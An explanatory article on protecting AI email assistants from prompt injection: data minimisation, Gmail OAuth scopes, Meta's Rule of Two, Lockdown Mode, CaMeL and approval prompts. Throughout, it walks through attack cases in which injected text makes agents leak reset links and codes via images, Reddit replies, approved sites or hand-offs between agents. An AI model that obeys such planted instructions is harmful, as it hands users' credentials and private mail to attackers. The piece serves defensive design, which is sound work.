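The minimiser was most reliable with facts that no task needed. It left out Social Security and driver's licence numbers every time, but included the user's age in half of the tasks that did not need it. The result for ID numbers is encouraging for credentials, which few tasks need, although the test contained no passwords or codes.

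The design also depends on a precise request. When the minimiser was given only the general area, such as health care, the share of unneeded facts it withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack.

### Later tests of the same approach

A year later, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, tried a similar filter on web agents. Their 246 tasks included writing a forum post based on an email thread that also contained irrelevant private details. Nobody was attacking the agent, so the test measured accidental leaks. When a model filtered the data first, the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent leaked nothing rose from about 64% to about 85%. The share of tasks completed fell by three to five percentage points.

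The paper calls this filtering ineffective, which seems harsh for a method that prevented more than half of the leaks. But instructing the agent to respect privacy, with worked examples, prevented about 92%. Such an instruction may be enough to prevent careless leaks, but it leaves the private data in the context, where an attacker can inject an instruction to reveal it.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) report the least favourable result in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, which they have since revised. They adapted AirGapAgent to GPT-5 and had it plan trips with an outside agent that could ask questions over many turns. The outside agent obtained the targeted private data in 67.3% of attacks. With no defence, GPT-5 disclosed the targeted data in 88.5% of a larger set of the same kind of attacks.

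Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the leaks to the filter's all-or-nothing choice. A traveller's home address is relevant to a trip, so the filter passes it on in full, and an attacker can then request it. But that does not explain why 64.6% of attacks on data unrelated to the trip also succeeded. The filter had to choose data once for a job that covered activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance. This is similar to the vague requests on which the original minimiser failed, so choosing data for one small task at a time may work better.

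Their own system replaces details with general descriptions, such as "adult" for an exact age, and converts the outside agent's messages into fixed fields such as a price or a date. It cut the success rate of the same attacks to 5.5%. The system had learned its rules from conversations involving the same two invented travellers, though it did nearly as well on two others. General descriptions alone reduced the rate only to 29.3% on the larger set, so the low rate depends on both the descriptions and the message conversion.

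AirGapAgent and this newer system both rely on the user's own data being trustworthy, and Abdelnabi and colleagues explicitly set aside injections in retrieved documents. But strangers write much of what is in a mailbox, so a minimiser that reads every message to choose among them could itself follow an attacker's instruction. For mail, it would be safer to base the choice on the user's request and on facts an attacker can't easily fake, such as a verified sender address.

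### What a mail permission covers

Deployed products mostly control access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in a user's account on another without the user's password. When a user connects a mailbox to an assistant, the mail provider lists the permissions, called scopes, that the assistant requests, and issues an access token if the user agrees. According to Okta's *Scopes for Gmail connector cards*, anyone who holds the token can perform the actions its scopes cover.

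Reading and sending mail can be separate scopes. Nylas, which sells software for connecting apps to mail services, lists one Google scope for apps that only read mail and another for apps that only send it. Kenney and colleagues recommend keeping read and write access separate. An assistant that can only send mail cannot find a reset link, but one that can only read mail can still leak the link, as Maria's did through an image. Google also has a scope that covers message headers, such as the sender, date and subject, but not the message text.

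None of these scopes limits an app to one sender or one message. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes would not solve this, because a scope describes a kind of action, while the message an assistant should open depends on the task. The same Gmail permission covers opening a flight confirmation and opening a password reset email. The paper proposes deriving permissions from the user's written request and using ordinary code to check each action against them.

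Developers can also choose more access than they need. Google lists the scopes that authorise each function of its services, and any one of them is enough to use that function. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), Google leaves the choice to the developer.

An access token typically expires after about an hour, but a connected app usually holds a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Short expiry limits how long a thief can use a copied access token, but it does little against an injection, because the assistant keeps renewing its own access. Revoking the connection stops both the thief and the injection.

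Limiting access by user has the same weakness. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built an office system in which only privileged employees could query a table of Social Security numbers. The attacker planted text in a public table. When a privileged employee asked an ordinary question, one agent read the text and fetched the numbers, and another emailed them out. At least one such attack worked on four of the five models tested, all except Claude Sonnet 4.

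### What ChatGPT requests from Gmail

ChatGPT's Gmail connection requires broad permission, so someone who only wants summaries also grants the right to send mail. OpenAI's *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, the Chinese edition of a help page on Google apps, lists a single Gmail scope, gmail.modify. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that this scope covers reading, composing and sending mail. It excludes only permanently deleting a message without first moving it to the trash.

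OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review the requested permissions before approving them. But only one Gmail scope is listed, so users mostly have to accept it or leave the mailbox unconnected. They can choose which account to connect, and since August 2026 they have been able to connect several, which lets one conversation search a personal and a work inbox together.

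Users can also choose when ChatGPT must ask for permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before every read to allowing every supported action. Changing the setting does not reduce the access Google has granted.

Administrators of company accounts can turn off individual actions, and ChatGPT then requests only the scopes that the remaining actions need. But gmail.modify is the only Gmail scope listed, so the token presumably still permits sending email after an administrator turns off that action in ChatGPT. OpenAI also warns that limits on actions may not apply to data ChatGPT has already synced.

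Some administrators can block ChatGPT from whole shared drives in Google Drive. OpenAI describes no equivalent for Gmail, such as restricting ChatGPT to one folder or hiding security messages from it. Users can set a scheduled task to start only when mail arrives from a particular sender, but the task keeps the connection's full permissions. Disconnecting Gmail ends future access but doesn't delete existing chats or saved memories.

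### An invented example: Thursday's flight

Suppose Maria's mailbox holds 10,000 messages, and 40 of them contain a security code or a reset link. In nine of the 40, the code is in the subject line. Her airline has sent her 60 messages, one of which contains a code for her frequent-flyer account. She asks her assistant to add Thursday's flight to her calendar. While adding it, the model reads an attacker's instruction to collect codes and reset links, and follows it.

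| What the assistant can read | Codes and links within reach | How the attacker's text could get in | Can it do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole mailbox | 40 | In any email | Yes |
| Headers only | 9 | In a subject line or a sender's name | Probably not, because the flight time is usually in the message |
| The airline's messages | 1 | In an email from a forged or hijacked airline address | Yes, if she booked with the airline |
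| The flight confirmation | 0 | In a fake confirmation chosen by mistake | Yes |

Narrower access leaves an attacker less to steal and shuts out most of the mail that could carry the attacker's instructions. If the assistant can read only the airline's emails to Maria, the attacker has to send one that passes as the airline's, which is much harder than sending her any email.

The last row is the safest even if the attack succeeds, because an assistant that picks a fake confirmation has only the attacker's own email in its context. The assistant could still put a false appointment in the calendar, because the task requires permission to write to it. A genuine confirmation is also sensitive, since many airlines let anyone with the booking reference and the passenger's surname change the booking.

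Headers alone are a poor compromise here, but ordinary code could first search them for the airline and the date, then open one matching message and pass only that message to the model. This fails if Maria booked through a travel agent, or if a friend forwarded the itinerary under the subject "see you soon".

### Where narrower access fails

An assistant limited to email headers can still read a code in a subject line, and Varonis needed only the subject line in SearchLeak. In the example, hiding the body of every message would still leave nine codes exposed.

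Most of Maria's 40 codes and links no longer work, so an attacker who collected them all might gain nothing. But the attacker can get around short expiry by triggering a fresh code, as in the Reddit attack on Comet. An assistant with access to the whole mailbox can read the new code as soon as it arrives. An assistant that sees only headers can read it if the service puts codes in its subject lines. An assistant limited to the airline's mail can read only a code from the airline. If the software has already chosen a single message to share, the assistant can't read a new code.

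This works only if software outside the model enforces the limit. If the model can retrieve more messages, so can an attacker who steers it. Defences often restrict which tools an agent may use but not what it may do with them. For example, a defence might let the assistant open messages without limiting which ones.

*Ajar* (2026) measures this excess access. Its benchmark lists exactly which actions are permitted for each task, down to the details of each request. Even the defences that came closest to allowing everything a task needed left more than 40 times as much excess access as these lists did. The benchmark's designers wrote the lists knowing the right answers, which no real product can have, but the lists show that an agent can complete the tasks with far less access than those defences allow.

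### Withholding security mail

Maria's 40 security messages are irrelevant to nearly everything she asks, so the software could leave them out of the assistant's searches. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that people often disagree about what violates their privacy, so fixed rules for personal information in general won't suit everyone. Credentials are an easier case because hardly anyone wants a stranger to have their reset link.

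*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes an older model for such a rule, the Hippocratic database, which attaches a purpose to each piece of data and checks it whenever a program requests access. A security code's purpose is to let its owner sign in, so a request to read the code for a summary or a flight time would fail the check.

A filter could recognize these messages as they arrive by their senders, wording and links. It would have to cover the messages themselves and their subject lines, previews and synced copies. It would also make mistakes. If it caught 95% of Maria's 40 security messages, two would remain. The 95% figure would overstate the protection, because an attacker would look for a service whose emails the filter misses and request a code from it. The filter would probably also miss a password that a colleague once typed into an ordinary email.

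Another drawback of hiding entire messages is that the user could miss warnings of a break-in. The filter could instead replace only the code or link with a placeholder, much as Abdelnabi and colleagues replace an exact age with "adult". The assistant could then tell Maria that her bank had reported a new sign-in, and she could open the original in her mail program.

Even without such a filter, users can have services send reset links and codes to a second mailbox that they never connect to an assistant. Changing the address at every service is tedious, but this works with any assistant and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Using an authenticator app also keeps codes out of email, but reset links still arrive there.

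### What narrower access costs

A personal assistant is useful partly because it finds things its user did not think to mention. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is inside your Gmail inbox and reviewing your calendar* describes a hypothetical user who asks what they have to do today and is reminded of an unread email. No one can specify that email in advance, so mail assistants tend to index everything. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) notes that any message may then end up in the model's context.

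For some requests, limiting the data is even harder because software cannot choose it from the user's request alone. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of asking an assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. In this case, the sender's message determines what the assistant looks up.

Limiting an assistant's data may only slightly reduce its usefulness on well-defined tasks. In the trip-planning tests, GPT-5 met slightly more of the user's goals when it saw general descriptions instead of exact details (98.8% against 96.6%). *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested three agents that operate a computer. A restrictive privacy instruction reduced leaks from 51.7% to 19.0% of the tasks they did not refuse, and their usefulness score rose from 63.2% to 78.9%. Usefulness may have improved because irrelevant data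 distracts a model. But these tests measure how well a model finishes a set task, so they are weak evidence about cases like the forgotten email.

Choosing the right data automatically is still difficult. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that more capable models can give good answers with less personal detail, but that current models are poor at predicting which details they can do without. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem how to grant minimal access without burdening the user when nobody knows at the start what the task will need.

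Asking the user to approve each read may not help, because the user may be no better than the assistant at judging what data a task needs. On ChatGPT's strictest setting, Maria would have to approve every read, and she could hardly tell from a short description of a search which of her 10,000 messages it would return. Some approval requests also include an "Always allow" button, so an impatient user can stop the requests for that account with one click. Zenity Labs warned of careless approval in Comet too.

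Users would probably answer permission requests more carefully if they saw fewer of them. The assistant could read ordinary mail within the limits of each task and ask only when it tried to open a message that the filter had held back. The filter holds back one message in 250 in Maria's mailbox. If the assistant asked to open one while she was adding a flight to her calendar, she would have good reason to refuse.

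## Blocking the path from private data to an attacker: the Rule of Two and CaMeL

For some tasks, such as helping with a contract, an assistant has to read sensitive mail. Limiting its access to that message does not stop it from sending the message to the wrong person. A designer can instead assume that the assistant will hold private data and will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and remove every route from the data to the attacker.

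One reason to design systems this way is that the alternatives have done badly. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. When attackers could revise their attempts, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences, and the 500 participants in an online competition defeated all 12.

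### Two properties out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit for agents that work without human supervision. Within one session, such an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should have a person approve its actions or use some other reliable check. Meta's list closely follows Willison's three conditions for a leak, but its last property covers changing things as well as sending data. Meta included changes because an agent that deletes a folder on a stranger's instructions does harm without leaking anything. Willison welcomed that addition.

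Meta illustrates the rule with a mail assistant that reads the inbox, summarizes new messages and sends replies. This assistant has all three properties, so a spam email could make it forward private mail. The rule permits three weaker versions.

| What the designer removes | What the assistant can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Read and answer mail from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with everyone else's mail, including new customers and most newsletters |
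| Sensitive access | Read strangers' mail and send messages from an account with nothing private in it | Nearly all the value of a personal assistant, which cannot see the user's own inbox |
| Unsupervised communication | Read the whole inbox and draft replies, but send them only to trusted recipients or after approval | Replies to new contacts while the user is away, and the time it takes to check drafts |

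Most people would choose the last version. The first is only as safe as its trusted senders' accounts, and an attacker may take over a friend's account. The second is mainly useful for testing.

But the last version protects mail only if the designer accounts for every way data can leave. An assistant that asks before sending mail but displays external images, as Maria's did, still has all three properties.

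An agent can also change which two capabilities it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web without access to internal systems, then permanently gives up outside communication before it opens them. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the context, and one of them may contain an instruction to send out private data once the agent has read it. Saved memory complicates this, because an instruction that an attacker planted in Copilot's memory would bring untrusted text into a new session that appeared to have none.

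### Whether two properties are safe

Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison soon objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do damage even if it sees no private data. Meta agreed and changed the label to "lower risk". One of the people behind the rule explained that it sets a minimum for preventing the worst outcomes, and that "sensitive systems" covers anything where a change would matter to the user. Under that reading, an agent without sensitive access can write only to places where mistakes do little harm, such as a sandbox.

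This answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because somebody has to decide which systems matter. The other pairs also leave some risk. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and cannot send anything can still give Maria a false summary that tells her to phone a fraudster. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the less serious harms that the rule does not prevent. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

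### Lockdown Mode

Some products let users remove one of the properties themselves. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, removes most of ChatGPT's ways to communicate externally. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026).

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files and prevents code written in its Canvas editor from using the network. ChatGPT may also not show images in ordinary answers. ShadowLeak would have failed under these restrictions, since it needed Deep Research to open a live page. However, the user loses ChatGPT's agent features, and search results may be out of date or missing.

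OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists several gaps in the setting. Injected instructions can still reach the model, for instance in an uploaded file, and can still make an answer wrong. The setting leaves memory on and does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can also switch it off for a single chat.

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks connected apps from accessing outside services live or making changes when this conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of an action. If an assistant can comment on a document that outsiders can open, the comment can carry private data out, much as a Reddit reply carried a code out of Comet.

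OpenAI originally described Lockdown Mode as unnecessary for most users and aimed it at people such as executives and security teams. Someone who has connected a mailbox full of password reset links to an assistant is similarly exposed, whatever their job, though OpenAI may be right about who attracts skilled attackers.

### Browsing without the user's accounts

Signed-out browsing lets an agent use the web without access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes such a mode in the Atlas browser, where the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies and could not sign in anywhere without specific approval. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.

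ChatGPT's several kinds of browsing differ in what an attacker could reach. The browser inside the desktop app keeps its own cookies and sign-ins. ChatGPT can also work in the user's normal Chrome profile through an extension, which gives it access to open tabs and existing sessions. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the built-in browser for public pages and the extension for tasks that need an existing session.

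A third option, the cloud browser, runs on a separate computer and starts with none of the user's sessions. When a site asks for a password, the user types it into a form that the model cannot see. However, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the sign-in persists for later tasks until it expires. A user who signs in to their mail on Monday to track a parcel may therefore give an agent access to that mailbox on Thursday, when it only needs to compare flights. Deleting the site's cookies after the first task prevents this, but few people are likely to remember to do it.

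Brave uses the same separation for its own agent. Its AI browsing runs in a profile with its own cookies and stored data because, Brave says, many users are signed in to their bank or email in their main profile. In the Reddit attack that Brave's researchers ran against Comet, an agent in such a profile could not have read the code from Gmail because it would have had no open Gmail session.

Google designed Chrome's agent to use the user's existing sessions, but only on sites relevant to the task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a component that selects those sites. It allows the agent only to read some of them, and to read, click and type on others. The component receives no web content, so instructions on a page cannot make it add a site. For example, an agent comparing recipes would have no access to the user's bank. Chrome's first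 version used a single list of sites where the agent could both read and act.

### Lists of approved destinations

A product that stays connected to the web can still limit requests to a list of approved sites. This stops the simplest leaks, such as the image request that carried Maria's reset link.

Lists of approved sites fail when an approved site can pass data on or let strangers collect it. In attacks on Copilot, Teams and Bing forwarded requests for the attackers, and a Google site that Superhuman had approved hosted the attacker's form. OpenAI also points out that many legitimate sites have addresses that redirect visitors, so checking only the first address can approve a request that ends at the attacker's server. However, a very strict list produces frequent warnings about harmless sites.

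OpenAI avoids much of this by checking whether the exact address was publicly known before the conversation. Chrome applies a similar rule to addresses that its model writes. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's check has made attacks more complex but hasn't solved the problem. The check also covers only data in the address itself, so it would have allowed Comet's reply on Reddit, where the agent typed the stolen code into a page that was already public.

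### CaMeL: planning before reading

Unlike rules about destinations, CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning) tracks what the assistant is sending and why. Edoardo Debenedetti, who had also worked on AgentDojo, published it in 2025 with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an assistant between two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no outside text, and writes the whole task as a short program. The quarantined model reads emails, documents and web pages, and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program and records where each value in it came from and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against a policy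 and allows or refuses the action.

Suppose Maria tells her assistant to send the meeting notes to Bob, whose address is in the notes. An attacker with access to the notes has added a line giving a false new address for Bob.

1. The planning model writes a program that fetches the notes, finds Bob's address in them and emails the notes to that address. It has not read the notes.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and records that they came from a shared document and that only Maria and her colleagues may read them.
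3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has to return an email address and nothing else.
4. The quarantined model believes the attacker's line and returns the false address. The interpreter records that this address came from the shared document.
5. The program reaches the step that sends the email. The policy requires a recipient from Maria herself or from her contacts, so the interpreter refuses to send it, or asks Maria first.

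The attacker fooled a model but got nothing. An added instruction in the planted line to look for password-reset links would have had even less effect, because the model that read it could not search the mailbox and the model that wrote the program never received it.

Without the policy, dividing the assistant in two would not have been enough. The program was correct, but the interpreter would still have sent the notes to the false address. A simpler precaution would have been to take Bob's address from Maria's contacts, so that the planted line could not have affected where the notes went.

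The record of permitted readers provides a second check. The attacker is not among the people who may read the notes, so a policy can refuse to send the email for that reason alone. This check is especially useful for credentials. If every reset link were marked as readable only by Maria, the interpreter could refuse to send one to anyone else, and no model would have to recognize the link as sensitive at that moment. Other software would still have to mark the link correctly when the message arrived.

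### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that an agent can take only the actions laid out in a plan that depends on trusted information. Outside text can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but it cannot add a new one. The interpreter's code enforces this guarantee however persuasive the planted text is, so repeated attempts do not weaken it.

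In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Later tests found greater drawbacks. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in *AttriGuard* and found that no attack succeeded, but the agent's usefulness fell by about 20% and it used about five times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because writing a program takes longer than choosing the next tool.

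*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with five fairly small models. Attack success rates stayed below 10%, whereas fixed attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 50.4% of the time. The rates were not all zero, which is compatible with CaMeL's guarantee because an attacker who cannot add an action may still be able to corrupt a value that a planned action uses. The policies are meant to prevent that.

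Somebody has to write those policies. A rule that recipients must come from Maria's contacts would block a reply to a new customer, and a looser rule might let an attacker's address through. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without policies because every choice would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. A company that deploys CaMeL has to choose policies, and a private user could hardly be expected to do so.

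Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. If Maria asks her assistant to complete the to-do list in a file, the planning model cannot write the program without reading the list. The defence from He and colleagues also excludes that request, because it lets anyone who can edit the file decide what the assistant does. Milder cases are common in everyday work, such as following up on whatever a client's email asks for.

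CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the request comes from the user. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived through a link and Copilot treated it as the victim's query, so a planning model would have trusted it too. A policy must also cover every way data can leave. Maria's request for a summary would produce a harmless plan, but the quarantined model writes the summary and could still include the image that leaked her reset link. To prevent this, the interpreter would have to treat displaying an outside image as sending data, or the app would have to refuse to load it.

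A plan's actions can reveal private data even if the plan sends no private text. For example, if a plan opens a supplier's web page only when an email confirms an order, the supplier can tell from its server log whether the email confirmed the order. One yes-or-no signal does little to help an attacker steal a six-digit code, because in the worst case at least half of the million possible codes remain, but about 20 such signals would identify the code. A plan that repeats a step once for each item in a private list also reveals the length of the list. An interpreter can close these channels by treating every action inside a branch as dependent on the private data that selected that branch, but it would then refuse more legitimate actions.

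### Later designs

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but many products now have one agent hand work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted data, but then included it in the message telling another agent what to send. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request and added the email to its plan.

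The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and preserves the records when a value moves between agents. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Because the last improvement is so small, the Slack demonstration is better evidence that the gap matters. It shows what an attacker could do after studying the system. Ordinary CaMeL did stop the OMNI-LEAK attack on an office database in all five trials, because that attack had to change the plan of the agent that read the planted text.

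Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks each action just before it happens, so a long task can fail at its last step after much wasted work. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the program into a map of all the routes it could take and checks them before anything runs. In the case of Bob, it would detect that the recipient's address comes from untrusted text and reject the plan. It then reports the problem to the planning model, which can try again, perhaps by looking in Maria's contacts. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

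Planning ahead is harder for agents that operate a screen, because what they should click depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write a complete program in advance, with branches for the situations the agent might meet. A quarantined model reports what the screenshots contain, and another check stops the task if it detects an attack. An attacker who controls the page can influence which branch the agent takes, so every branch needs to be safe.

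AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues tested against CaMeL, gives up CaMeL's guarantee in exchange for smaller drawbacks. The agent reads outside text and proposes actions as usual. AttriGuard then repeats the step with a version of the text that keeps the facts but weakens any instructions as much as it can. If the agent still proposes the action, the user's request probably caused it. If the agent no longer proposes it, the outside text was probably the cause, and AttriGuard blocks the action.

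| Design | Attack success in its tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as He and colleagues tested it | 0% | About 20% less useful, five times the tokens |
| AttriGuard | 0% for fixed attacks, 6.6% on Gemini 2.5 for attackers who knew the defence | About 3% less useful, twice the tokens, no guarantee |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0% | Fewer tasks completed, with a modest loss for the strongest models |

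Letting through 6.6% of attacks is a good result for a defence of this type, as other defences that had done well against fixed attacks let through between 29.5% and 82% in the same test. That rate would still worry anyone whose mailbox receives many attempts. Multi-CaMeL offers a guarantee, and its drawbacks shrank as the models improved, presumably because better models write better programs. They should keep shrinking if this trend continues.

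Chrome has adopted part of the idea. A second model, which Parker says was partly inspired by CaMeL, reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. It sees a description of the action and no raw web content, so instructions on a page cannot reach it directly. However, the model that plans the actions reads web pages, and the veto still depends on a model's judgement. Chrome's design therefore makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, whereas CaMeL rules out changes to the plan.

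### What a person can tell from an approval request

All of these designs leave some decisions to the user. The Rule of Two requires supervision for an agent with all three properties, CaMeL's interpreter can prompt the user before a doubtful action, and Chrome's agent prompts the user before it makes a purchase, sends a message or signs in with a saved password. How well this protects the user depends on what the request shows.

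According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's approval card for a connected app describes the app and the proposed action. Its warning about an unverified link shows the full address and says that the link may contain information from the conversation. In some cases, OpenAI shows the user the exact information ChatGPT would send. This is the most helpful of the three, because someone who sees their own street address next to the name of an unknown site can understand the danger without knowing about prompt injection.

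Credentials are harder to recognize. A reset link looks like any other long web address, and in ShadowLeak the model disguised the data before sending it, so the user would have seen a meaningless string and a plausible explanation. An attacker who steers the agent can also influence any explanation the agent writes, so the software around the model should take the destination and content from the action itself.

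Approval requests also seldom include the reason for an action. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to email Bob, and it requests approval to send the meeting notes to an address that contains his name. The attacker could have registered that address that morning, but Maria would probably approve the request because it matches what she asked for. With CaMeL's records, the approval window could show her that the address came from a document other people can edit and that it differs from the one in her contacts. An ordinary agent keeps no such records, so it could not reliably provide this information.

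Users are also unlikely to keep reading approval requests carefully if they see many of them. An assistant that asks 20 times a day makes 7,300 requests a year, and perhaps one of them results from an attack. Meta itself warns of users "blindly confirming" a request, and expects human approval to be disruptive or ineffective for some background tasks. It hopes other agents can eventually do the supervising.

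Vendors use different defaults for user approval. ChatGPT's cloud browser requests approval before visiting a new site and again before taking an action with serious consequences, even on a site the user has allowed. Claude's side panel in Chrome approves actions automatically unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that Claude screens its own actions and pauses only for those it classifies as needing approval. This avoids most approval requests, but it relies on the judgement of the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

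Approval works best for rare actions whose danger is visible, such as the first email to an unfamiliar address or a change to an account's recovery settings. It works poorly for reading mail or opening links, which an assistant does constantly and which look the same whether or not an attacker caused them. A fixed rule in the software is safer for those actions, even if it sometimes blocks something the user wanted.
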